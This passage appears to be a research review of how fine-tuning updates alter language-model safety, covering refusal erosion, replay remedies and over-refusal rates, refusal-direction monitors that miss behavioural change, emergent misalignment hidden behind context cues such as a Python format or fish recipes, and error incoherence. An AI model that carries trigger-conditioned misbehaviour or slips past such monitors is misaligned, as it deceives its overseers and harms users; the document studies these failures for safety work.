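Shihab and colleagues say that coverage deteriorates several updates before accuracy shows a comparable drop. A measure that falls faster will always reach a given loss first, even if the two decline together. Suppose each update lowers accuracy by 1 point and coverage by 3.4 points. Coverage will have lost ten points after three updates, and accuracy after ten. This seven-update lead gives no extra warning, because anyone tracking accuracy could have forecast its ten-point drop just as early.

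The greater sensitivity is still useful. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error is about 0.9 points for coverage near 90% and 1.5 points for accuracy near 60%. After one such update, the tester would probably notice the fall in coverage but miss the fall in accuracy.

Coverage would be a leading indicator if a fall at one checkpoint helped predict a later loss of accuracy, after controlling for current accuracy. Shihab and colleagues do not report testing this. Their main comparison measures the losses of coverage and accuracy at the end of each sequence, and in their most striking cases there was no substantial loss of accuracy for coverage to predict.

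Coverage may also give little advance warning. Accuracy falls when the model stops preferring correct answers that it used to prefer. In the cold-remedy example, the probability of a correct answer could fall from 95% to 40% while the answer stayed in the set, even though one more small shift might put another answer on top. Coverage would miss that decline and instead reflect changes on questions the assistant already got wrong. The tester would learn more about future errors from the questions it still gets right, by measuring the correct answer's lead in probability over its closest rival.

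The evidence therefore supports using coverage as a more sensitive measure of shifts in a model's probabilities, some of which also lower its accuracy. Whether coverage can forecast a loss of accuracy remains untested.

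## When safety changes on some kinds of request and not others

A chatbot should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, even those that sound suspicious, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Testers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model fulfils, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests it refuses. An update that makes a model more likely to refuse any request lowers the attack success rate but raises over-refusal, so testers need both figures to judge whether the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

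### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can make it more willing to fulfil harmful requests. This is puzzling, because training on one input changes the answer to another only if their gradients overlap, and refusals seem to depend on a small number of directions in a space with billions of dimensions, one for each weight. If a model has 8 billion weights, any given set of 100 directions would contain, on average, only one part in 80 million of a random update's squared length.

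Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the overlap can start near zero and still grow. The direction of each update depends on the current weights, so it turns as the weights move. Suppose the first update has no component in the directions that matter for refusals, but the curvature of the training loss makes that component grow at a constant rate a. After training for a time t, the weights have moved ½at² in those directions. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, because the original model sits at an optimum where the slope is zero. If λ is the sharpness of the curve there, then

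loss of safety ≈ ½λ(½at²)² = λa²t⁴ / 8

According to the theorem, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. As a simplification, training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage. The theorem assumes that the new task's curvature pushes the weights toward the sensitive directions, so it does not prove that every harmless dataset weakens refusals.

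Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured curvature before and after single fine-tuning runs. They gave versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until the attack success rate was 0%, then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless instructions. The attack success rate rose to between 60% and 86%. Other abilities declined much less. For example, the accuracy of a Llama model trained on science questions fell from 91% to 77% after the same fine-tuning.

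Guo and colleagues measure sharpness by how strongly the probability of a target answer responds to the most damaging small change in the weights. In one part of the last layer, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal.

The sharpness figures are weak evidence of a cause. The gradient of an answer's log-probability tends to grow as the answer becomes less likely, and refusals had become less likely, so we would expect some rise in sharpness whatever caused the damage. In another test, copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But those activations feed almost directly into the choice of the first word, so copying them would have nearly the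 same effect even if the damage were in earlier layers.

The ease of repair is better evidence that the model had kept the ability to refuse. Training on ten safety examples was enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. Starting the model's answer with an apology, without any training, lowered the rate from 60% to 2% in one model and from 86% to 35% in another.

Training a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights delayed the damage. After 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate of the standard Llama model was 2.4% with an adapter and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rate with an adapter had risen to 44.8%. A developer who tested an adapter after one small update could conclude too early that the training data was safe.

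### Which examples do the most damage

An earlier explanation was that fine-tuning weakens safety because of a minority of training examples whose gradients conflict with it. To test this, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 100 examples with the least conflict. With one way of ranking conflict, a model's attack success rate was 54%, compared with 83% after training on random examples. With another, a model's rate was slightly higher with the low-conflict examples than with random ones, at 71% compared with 63%. Conflict seems to affect how much fine-tuning damages safety, but training on low-conflict examples does not keep a model safe.

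In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the length of each example's gradient, or how strongly the example changes the weights in training. They chose 3,000 of 15,000 harmless instructions in three different ways and fine-tuned a model on each selection. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
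| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients had unremarkable content but very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 55 for those near the median. Many asked the model to classify something or answer from a given text. Bach and colleagues suggest that these examples have large gradients because the model would normally write a much longer reply.

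They then trained models on four tasks in sequence, using only the 20% of each batch closest to the median gradient. Averaged over the checkpoints, this lowered the attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using less data explains only part of the reduction, since random selection gave 31.1% and 31.9%. Limiting the size of each update while keeping all the examples gave 31.2% at best on Qwen2.5-7B. Selecting by median gradient also beat random selection in two other task orders on Llama.

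Bach and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Their method includes no examples of refusals, so there is no obvious reason it would make a model refuse more, but the models could still have differed in how they treated harmless requests that look suspicious.

### Replaying safety examples

Most other remedies mix safety examples into the new training data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on one further task. With plain fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 66.0% after mathematics, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Of the continual-learning methods they tried, dark experience replay (DER) was the most effective overall. It stores some safety examples together with the scores that the safe model assigned to each possible next token, and trains the new model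 to reproduce those scores while it learns the task. DER kept the attack success rate below 1% on all three tasks, with an accuracy in mathematics of 22.0%, compared with 24.8% under plain fine-tuning.

The low figure for film reviews seems to conflict with the idea that short answers do the most damage, because this task has the shortest answers of the three. But the figure may not measure safety well. A model that has learned to reply "positive" or "negative" might give the same reply to a harmful request, and a judge would count that as safe.

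DER seems far more effective than selecting examples by gradient, but the two studies used different models and tasks, and Alssum and colleagues trained on only one task after safety training. DER also needs safety examples (250 for every 5,000 task examples in these experiments), whereas gradient selection needs none.

DER's main drawback was over-refusal. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, DER refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. Another method, learning without forgetting, makes the new model's internal activations on the task data match the safe model's. It refused only 3.0% of the harmless requests at a similar attack success rate, but it failed when the harmful share rose to a fifth, and 55.6% of attacks succeeded.

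### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, extended this work to longer sequences. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks, in all six possible orders: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. After each task, they measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests.

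Every task order left both models less safe than they were at the start. On average, plain fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The final task made a large difference. Each final-task figure in this table is the average of two orders.

| Final task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 5.8% |
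| Code | 62.5% | 22.1% |
| German summaries | 68.2% | 30.9% |
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |

A task's effect also depended on what the model had learned before it. Science questions raised Llama's attack success rate by 4.6 points when they came first, and by 12.9 and 21.7 points when they came last. They raised Mistral's rate more when they came first, by 13.3 points, than when they came last, by 3.7 and 8.4 points. Code training raised Mistral's rate by 7.1 points when it came first, but lowered it by between 2 and 15 points in all four orders where it came later. With 240 requests, the smallest of these falls could be noise.

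These results limit what a developer can learn from a single fine-tuning run. A developer who tested code training only on the original Mistral model might have concluded that it makes the model less safe, but the same training later in the sequence partly reversed earlier damage. The attack success rate can both rise and fall during the sequence, so a low rate at one checkpoint does not mean that the whole sequence has been harmless.

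### Less harm or more refusal

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested two replay training signals separately, using 500 stored safety examples (350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers). Supervised replay trains the model to reproduce the stored answers, while distillation trains it to match the original model's token scores on those answers, as DER does.

On Mistral, supervised replay lowered the attack success rate by 51.1 points compared with the original model and raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Distillation lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. These figures are averages over three of the six orders. Over-refusal was measured on OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse as if they were harmful.

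A rough measure of how well a model separates harmless requests from harmful ones is the share of harmless requests it answers minus the share of harmful requests it fulfils. For the original Mistral, this gap is 87.0 − 52.1 = 34.9 points. The table repeats the calculation for each training method and for XSTest, a second set of harmless requests.

| Mistral-7B | Harmful requests fulfilled | OR-Bench-hard answered | Gap, in points | XSTest answered | Gap, in points |
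| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 52.1% | 87.0% | 34.9 | 95.2% | 43.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 96.1% | 26.5 | 97.2% | 27.6 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 33.6% | 32.6 | 72.0% | 71.0 |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 81.9% | 35.2 | 92.1% | 45.4 |
| Both signals | 7.1% | 39.5% | 32.4 | 82.7% | 75.6 |

On OR-Bench-hard, the gap changed by only −2.3 points with supervised replay and +0.3 with distillation. By this measure, both methods made the model more reluctant in general without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On a probe set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, average compliance would fall from 70% to 17% under supervised replay, while the variance between the two kinds (a quarter of the squared gap) would fall only from 0.030 to 0.027.

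On XSTest, however, supervised replay widened the gap by 27.9 points. The original model answered nearly all of these requests, and the retrained one still answered 72%. The extra refusals therefore fell most heavily on borderline requests, so whether the model appears to have become more discerning depends on how many borderline requests the probe set contains.

The results for Llama depend even more on the choice of harmless requests. The original Llama refused 72.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. Plain fine-tuning cut this to 11.1% but raised the attack success rate from 5.8% to 38.3%. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 21.8 to 50.6 points when measured with OR-Bench-hard, but shrank from 89.4 to 58.2 points with XSTest.

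A shift in log-odds changes percentages most near 50%, which also distorts gaps in percentage points. If all requests of a kind had the same chance of an answer, a uniform shift that cut Mistral's harmful compliance from 52.1% to 1.0% would have cut its compliance on OR-Bench-hard from 87.0% to about 6%. It actually fell only to 33.6%. Real requests vary, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a constant gap does not rule out some improvement in discrimination.

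The gap also compares two scores that come from different prompts and different automated judges. One judge decided whether answers to harmful requests were harmful, and the other whether answers to harmless requests were refusals. A useless answer to a harmful request counts as safe even if the model tried to help. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not have people check the judges' labels, so a gap of 35 points has no precise meaning in itself, and changes of two or three points are too small to interpret.

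A model trained by distillation can only be as safe as the model it copies. Mistral fulfilled half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, and distillation kept most of that behaviour. Alssum and colleagues got much lower attack success rates with the same technique, probably in part because they copied a model that had just completed safety training.

The mix of stored examples also matters. In two orders on Mistral with both signals, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced the 350 harmful and 150 harmless examples with 250 of each. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 and 15 points, and the attack success rate rose by 6 and 1 points. A developer who tracked only performance on the three tasks would not have noticed any of these differences. Mistral's final code-completion score, for instance, was between 53 and 54 with every method.

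### The internal refusal direction

Some researchers monitor refusals inside the model. They average a layer's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and use the difference between the averages as a refusal direction. In many models, removing this direction from the activations stops most refusals. A tester might therefore hope to detect a loss of safety by checking whether updates have rotated the direction, without generating and judging answers.

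Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that how far the direction rotated was a poor guide to behaviour. They measured rotation by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction has not turned and 0 if it has turned by a right angle. On Mistral, the similarity to the original direction was 0.737 after plain fine-tuning and 0.718 after supervised replay, but the model fulfilled 69.6% of harmful requests after plain fine-tuning and 1.0% after supervised replay. Distillation kept the direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.976, but the attack success rate was 46.7%.

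The refusal direction may also stop controlling refusals. Removing each Llama model's own refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. The model trained with supervised replay might refuse through a different mechanism, or the direction might have moved to another layer, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado examined only one layer per model. Either way, a monitor built around the original direction could miss a change in behaviour or raise an alarm about a model that had become safer.

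### Emergent misalignment

The studies described so far trained models on harmless data, but emergent misalignment begins with training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In the original 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for instance by praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

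The misbehaviour appears in only some answers, and how often it appears varies by question. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result. They then asked each model eight open questions, 100 times each, in a format that resembled the code training. On average, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose. But for some questions they were most common at an intermediate share, and for others they appeared suddenly once the share passed a threshold. One such question offered to grant the model a single wish. To check that the pattern was not noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of the key shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap.

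These were separate models trained on different data mixtures, so they do not show how one model changes over time. But they show that more bad data can raise the average rate of misbehaviour while lowering it on a particular question. A tester who followed only a few questions could misjudge the trend.

### Misbehaviour confined to a context

Emergent misalignment can also disappear from ordinary tests but remain on other kinds of request. In the mixed-data experiment, misaligned answers to the plain questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Dubiński and colleagues then added an instruction to write each answer as a text string in Python. The instruction is harmless but resembles the code in the training data.

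| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, with the Python instruction | GPT-4.1, with the Python instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Subject matter can also act as a cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. When fish recipes made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. On versions with a nautical theme, the rate of misaligned answers was 1.4% for a question about guests for a seafood dinner, 4.3% for one about making quick money in the maritime industry and 8.7% for a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was no lower than before training.

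Suppose a probe set has 90 ordinary prompts and ten with the Python instruction. Before training, no prompt gets a misaligned answer. Afterwards, the rate of misaligned answers is still zero on the ordinary prompts but 25% on the other ten. The average over the whole set is only 2.5%, while the between-input spread has risen from zero to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.0056. A tester who used only the ordinary prompts, without the Python cue, would still measure zero for both.

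A model can answer the same question safely in one format and unsafely in another, so a large part of this spread is between different wordings of a question. Testers can look for it by asking each question in several formats, particularly those that appeared in recent training data. Even then, if a prompt gets an unsafe answer 25% of the time, a single attempt would miss the problem three times out of four.

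In the experiment closest to continual learning, Dubiński and colleagues trained models first on insecure code and then on harmless conversations, a step developers might well try as a repair. They report that after 10,000 harmless conversations, models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. This may be because the gradients of ordinary conversations overlap little with those of code-like prompts, so the repair mostly affects ordinary prompts. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this explanation.

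Inoculation prompting, another countermeasure, adds an instruction during training that permits the bad behaviour, such as saying that cheating on coding tasks is allowed. The aim is to keep the model from learning to behave badly in general. It removed misalignment on the ordinary questions, but instructions similar in form to the training instruction brought the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. This effect was weaker, but still present, when the models trained on answers they had generated themselves.

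Evidence of such conditional behaviour goes back to 2025. Dubiński and colleagues note that the original study of emergent misalignment included one case, in models trained on sequences of numbers. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further safety training. The newer experiments are small and artificial, and they use far more bad data than a careful developer would let through, although a mixture with only 5% insecure code still had some effect. A system that learns from its users could take in a similar batch of bad data by accident, and later harmless updates might then hide the effect from its regular tests.

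## Whether updates make behaviour more erratic

Models trained on insecure code misbehaved on only some attempts at the same prompt. An update may therefore change how predictable a model is, as well as how safe or capable it is on average. Random mistakes are harder to find and correct than consistent ones.

### Error incoherence

Error incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance over repeated attempts:

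error incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0. Two assistants each answer 100 questions about medicines many times, and both are wrong 20% of the time. The consistent assistant always gets the same 20 questions wrong, while the erratic one answers each question wrongly on a fifth of its attempts.

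| | Consistent assistant | Erratic assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Squared bias | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

The variance here is the within-input spread. When answers are scored right or wrong, error incoherence is the chance that a second attempt at a question succeeds after the first has failed. That chance is 80% for the erratic assistant and zero for the consistent one.

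Multiple-choice tests allow a finer measure of error incoherence, based on the probability that the model gives each option. The error on one attempt is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct option. If a model choosing between two options gives the correct one 90% on one attempt and 10% on the next, its average error is 1.20. The geometric mean of each option's two probabilities, rescaled so that the options add up to one, is 50%. The bias is the error of that average answer, 0.69, and the remaining 0.51 is variance. Error incoherence is variance's share of the average error, here 42%. A model that gives the correct option 30% every time has the same average error, but all of it is bias.

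### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study the ways in which capable AI systems will fail. A system's errors would be mostly bias if it consistently pursued the wrong goal, and mostly variance if it acted without a stable goal.

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would resist being shut down. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, it made three attempts with each of ten random sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance partly reflects the prompt's wording. On SWE-bench, each attempt received a 1 or a 0 for every test that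 the repaired program had to pass. The open-ended safety questions had no single right answer from which to measure bias, so the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only the variance.

In every model and task, error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, on SWE-bench, the number of actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both.

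This controls for the difficulty of the question, but it does not show that long reasoning causes erratic errors. A long argument can support almost any of the options, whichever model writes it, while a short one may support only one or two. A model may also reason for longer on attempts where it has already become confused.

Error incoherence did not change consistently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps toward the minimum of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias shrank much faster, so error incoherence increased. In an earlier survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence,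 and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. For the erratic assistant above, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and error incoherence from 80% to 50%. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment cannot average its actions this way.

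### The dispute over the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning, and that the "Hot Mess" paper and the publicity around it switch between the two meanings. By the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand is almost entirely incoherent, even though it rarely makes mistakes.

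Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, accepted the point about the broken model. But he argued that high error incoherence would still be good news about a powerful model, because any wrong goal it pursued would not persist over time or across copies. Error incoherence describes what a model's errors look like, and developers' efforts to reduce the number of errors do not directly affect it. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to use the term "error incoherence" and to describe its relation with intelligence as inconsistent.

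The critics also object that a lack of ability is different from a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the path to the bottom, and nothing suggests that they were aiming somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein questioned the distinction, since a lack of ability can itself make a model tend to behave in a certain way. He also argued that simple measurements across model sizes are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The distinction still matters when repairing a model. If an update damages the pharmacy assistant's knowledge of doses, the assistant may give the same wrong dose every time, and the remedy is to teach it the right one.

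Another objection is that the measure merges failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an early instruction during a long task, act without looking up something it could easily have checked, or weigh two conflicting principles wrongly. A tester could separate some of these cases by repeating the instruction just before the agent acts. If the failure disappears, the agent had probably lost track of the instruction.

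Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a sensible model may vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options, and that neither is a worrying kind of incoherence. They also reanalysed the raw data from the study by Hägele and colleagues and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. The finding about reasoning length therefore seems more secure than any claim that capable models are erratic.

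### From separate models to successive updates

Hägele and colleagues compared separate, finished models rather than following one model through a series of updates, so applying their results to continual learning is an inference. If updates lead an assistant to reason for longer or take on longer tasks, its errors might become less consistent, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The ratio can also mislead testers who use it to compare checkpoints. Suppose an assistant always fails 20 of 100 questions, fails another 10 on half its attempts and always answers the rest correctly. Its error rate is 25% and its variance is 0.025, so its error incoherence is 10%. An update then corrects 15 of the consistent mistakes and changes nothing else. The error rate falls to 10% and the variance stays at 0.025, so error incoherence rises to 25% even though no answer has become more erratic.

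If an update instead collapsed the assistant's behaviour into one fixed answer to every question, the variance and error incoherence would both fall to zero. A tester therefore needs the squared bias and the variance separately, just as a change in the intraclass correlation is hard to interpret without both of its components.

### Models that contradict themselves

Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with ordinary ones, a comparison that bears more directly on updates. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that were about serious matters or had an obviously desirable answer, so that ambiguity and indifference were unlikely to explain any variation. Each model answered each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the 20 answers by position, counting positions as different only if no one could sincerely hold both. Graham and colleagues calculated the entropy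 of the groups using natural logarithms. One dissenting answer among the 20 gives 0.20, and an even split between two positions gives 0.69.

Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. The fine-tuned models were all versions of GPT-4.1 trained on narrow data, such as insecure code, answers that exploit a scoring rule, or politically slanted economics. Their averages were 0.10 to 0.85 higher. When Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code model 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on facts matching Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?"

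A model with emergent misalignment that gives misaligned answers on a quarter of its attempts might hold a harmful goal and hide it the rest of the time, or it might have no stable character. The average rate is the same in both cases, but many of the contradictions that Graham and colleagues found fit the second description better.

Loss of ability may explain part of the effect. The two least consistent models, one trained on insecure code and the other on exploiting scoring rules, lost 16 and 20 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Most of the others lost no accuracy on it, so loss of ability cannot explain the whole effect.

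Training data with fuller reasoning made three of the models more consistent, but they were still much less consistent than ordinary models. Mixing harmless data into the economics training returned consistency to its original level. Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials and fine-tuned each model once, so the experiments do not show whether inconsistency builds up over many updates. If the result holds, an assistant that learns from a varied stream of users should become less erratic than one that trains repeatedly on a single narrow task.

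### Repeating the test

An update can also make the safety score less repeatable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two openly available models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of general instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of the run's five passes through the data. With a further experiment on Llama, this produced 150 checkpoints. They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and measured harmfulness as the share of requests that the model fulfilled.

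Each checkpoint was tested five times at a temperature of 0.7 to see how repeatable its score was. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

But fine-tuning also raised the average score substantially, and the average limits how much repeated scores can vary. The total variance of a yes/no score is p(1 − p), and the within-input spread cannot exceed it. With 440 requests and an average of 0.75, the standard deviation of the score from sampling noise is therefore at most

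√(0.75 × 0.25 / 440) ≈ 0.02

The best and worst of five repeated scores typically differ by about 2.3 standard deviations, so a gap of nearly 0.05 would not be surprising.

This limit is highest when the average is 50%. Suppose fine-tuning raised a model's harmfulness score from 0.10 to 0.50. The largest typical gap would grow from 0.033 to 0.055, even if within-input spread made up the same share of the total variance before and after. A move from 0.25 to 0.75 would leave the limit unchanged, so a change in the average can explain some cases of widening but not all. The gap between the best and worst of five scores is also a rough measure that typically varies by more than a third of its average. The wider gaps are thus weak evidence that fine-tuning made individual answers more random. Testing each request several times would settle this, because a tester could then compare the within-input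 spread with its limit at each checkpoint.

### Repeating the training

Run-to-run spread is the variation between models trained identically except for the random seed. Fraser and colleagues found the largest spread in Llama after four passes through Dolly, where the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. They measured these scores at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap of 0.09 includes sampling noise as well as the effect of the seed.

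If sampling noise were as large as it could be and the seed had no effect, a gap this wide would appear in about 2% of groups of five. But the main experiments contained 20 such groups (two models, two datasets and five passes), so the chance of at least one gap this wide would be roughly 30%. The extreme case alone does not prove that the seed matters. The real noise was probably smaller, because the models treat some requests nearly the same way on every attempt, which strengthens the case for a seed effect. The tests at temperature zero provide better evidence. Sampling noise should be absent there, and Fraser and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the seed.

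A gap of 0.09 between the highest and lowest of five models suggests a standard deviation of about 0.039. Removing the maximum sampling noise leaves about 0.033 for run-to-run spread. This is probably too high as a general figure, since it comes from the widest gap. But even with half that spread, a developer who trained one model on each of two datasets and found a three-point difference in harmfulness could not tell whether the data or the seed was responsible.

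A company that keeps updating one central model sees only one of the paths its training could have taken. If each user has a separately adapted copy, many of those paths are taken at once. Two people with similar histories could then have assistants that differ in safety by chance, and testing one copy would provide little evidence about the other.

Fraser and colleagues then tested whether the damage came from the training data or from fine-tuning itself. They replaced the answers in both datasets with Llama's own and repeated the training. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers, and only slightly more harmful than Llama before fine-tuning. This fits the evidence that updates disturb a model less when they train it on answers it already tends to give.

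### Toxicity among the answers

A yes/no score records whether a model answered a harmful request but not how harmful the answer was. For requests for hate speech, Fraser and colleagues also used Perspective API, a content-moderation tool, to score the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the average and maximum toxicity of Mistral's answers and spread the scores more widely. Llama fulfilled more requests after the same training, but the toxicity of its answers changed much less.

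The wider spread in Mistral may come partly from a change in which requests it answered. Fraser and colleagues scored only the answers that counted as fulfilling the request. If the original model answered only the milder requests and the fine-tuned model also answered the worst ones, the spread would grow even if the answers to each request were no more variable. A paired comparison would have to use only the requests that both models answered.

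The toxicity scores are also an imperfect guide to harm. Given the same request for abuse of Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user on one attempt and wrote a racist attack on another. The rebuke scored 0.548 and the attack 0.654, so even a large difference between a model's answers to the same request may barely change the score.

### Lost fluency that looks like a safety change

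Some apparent changes in safety occur because the model has stopped writing proper answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen3 models on five harmless datasets. Two of these, ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions), required very short answers. They then gave each checkpoint 1,840 harmful requests and used another model, Llama Guard, to judge the answers.

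After training on the short-answer tasks, some models answered the safety questions in the same short form, often with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these letters as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone cause harm. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, for the checkpoints with the best accuracy on each task.

| Training task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
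| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| ARC | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the large swings on the science and true/false tasks to incoherent answers and an unreliable judge. It is therefore equally doubtful that training on science questions made both models dangerous and that training on true/false questions made the smaller one much safer. A model that replies "False" to a request for bomb-making instructions has given no help, but this does not show that it would refuse if it could still write a full answer.

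The same confusion can affect evaluations of remedies. SafeLoRA adjusts a fine-tuned adapter's changes to fit the direction in which the original safety training moved the weights. For Qwen3-4B trained on ARC, the safest version lowered the harmfulness rate from 48.7% to 4.5% and accuracy from 86.9% to 84.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that SafeLoRA also reduced the loss of coherence on this task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model writing ordinary sentences again, which Llama Guard can judge properly.

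Safety tests can disagree even when a model's answers are fluent. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, which contains longer answers, the harmfulness rate measured by Llama Guard fell between the first and fifth passes, while the compliance rate measured by the SORRY-Bench judge rose. The two judges measure different things, since a model can respond to a harmful request with safe advice. The results also depended on which requests were used. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts.

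Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of answers alongside their safety. Perplexity is high when a separate language model assigns a text low probability, as it often does with garbled writing. Among the Qwen3-4B checkpoints, the harmfulness rate tended to rise with perplexity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the training task, to test whether a model that now answers in single letters will pick a harmful option.

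Perplexity would not detect a model that gave the same fluent sentence to every request, so a tester should also count the model's distinct answers. If a model replies "C" to all 1,840 requests, its safety scores can still vary widely across requests, but only because the judge scores the same answer differently depending on the request.

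## Whether fluctuations rise before a sudden change

Some natural systems fluctuate more as they approach a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they shift abruptly into another state, as when dryland vegetation collapses into desert. If AI models did the same, growing swings in a model's answers between checkpoints might be an early sign of a sudden loss of safety or a sudden new capability. The theory is well developed, but it has a mixed record in other sciences, and researchers have hardly tested it on models that keep learning.

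### Critical slowing down

In the simplest model, a quantity x has a resting value of zero. A force pulls it back toward zero at rate r, while random disturbances of size s push it around:

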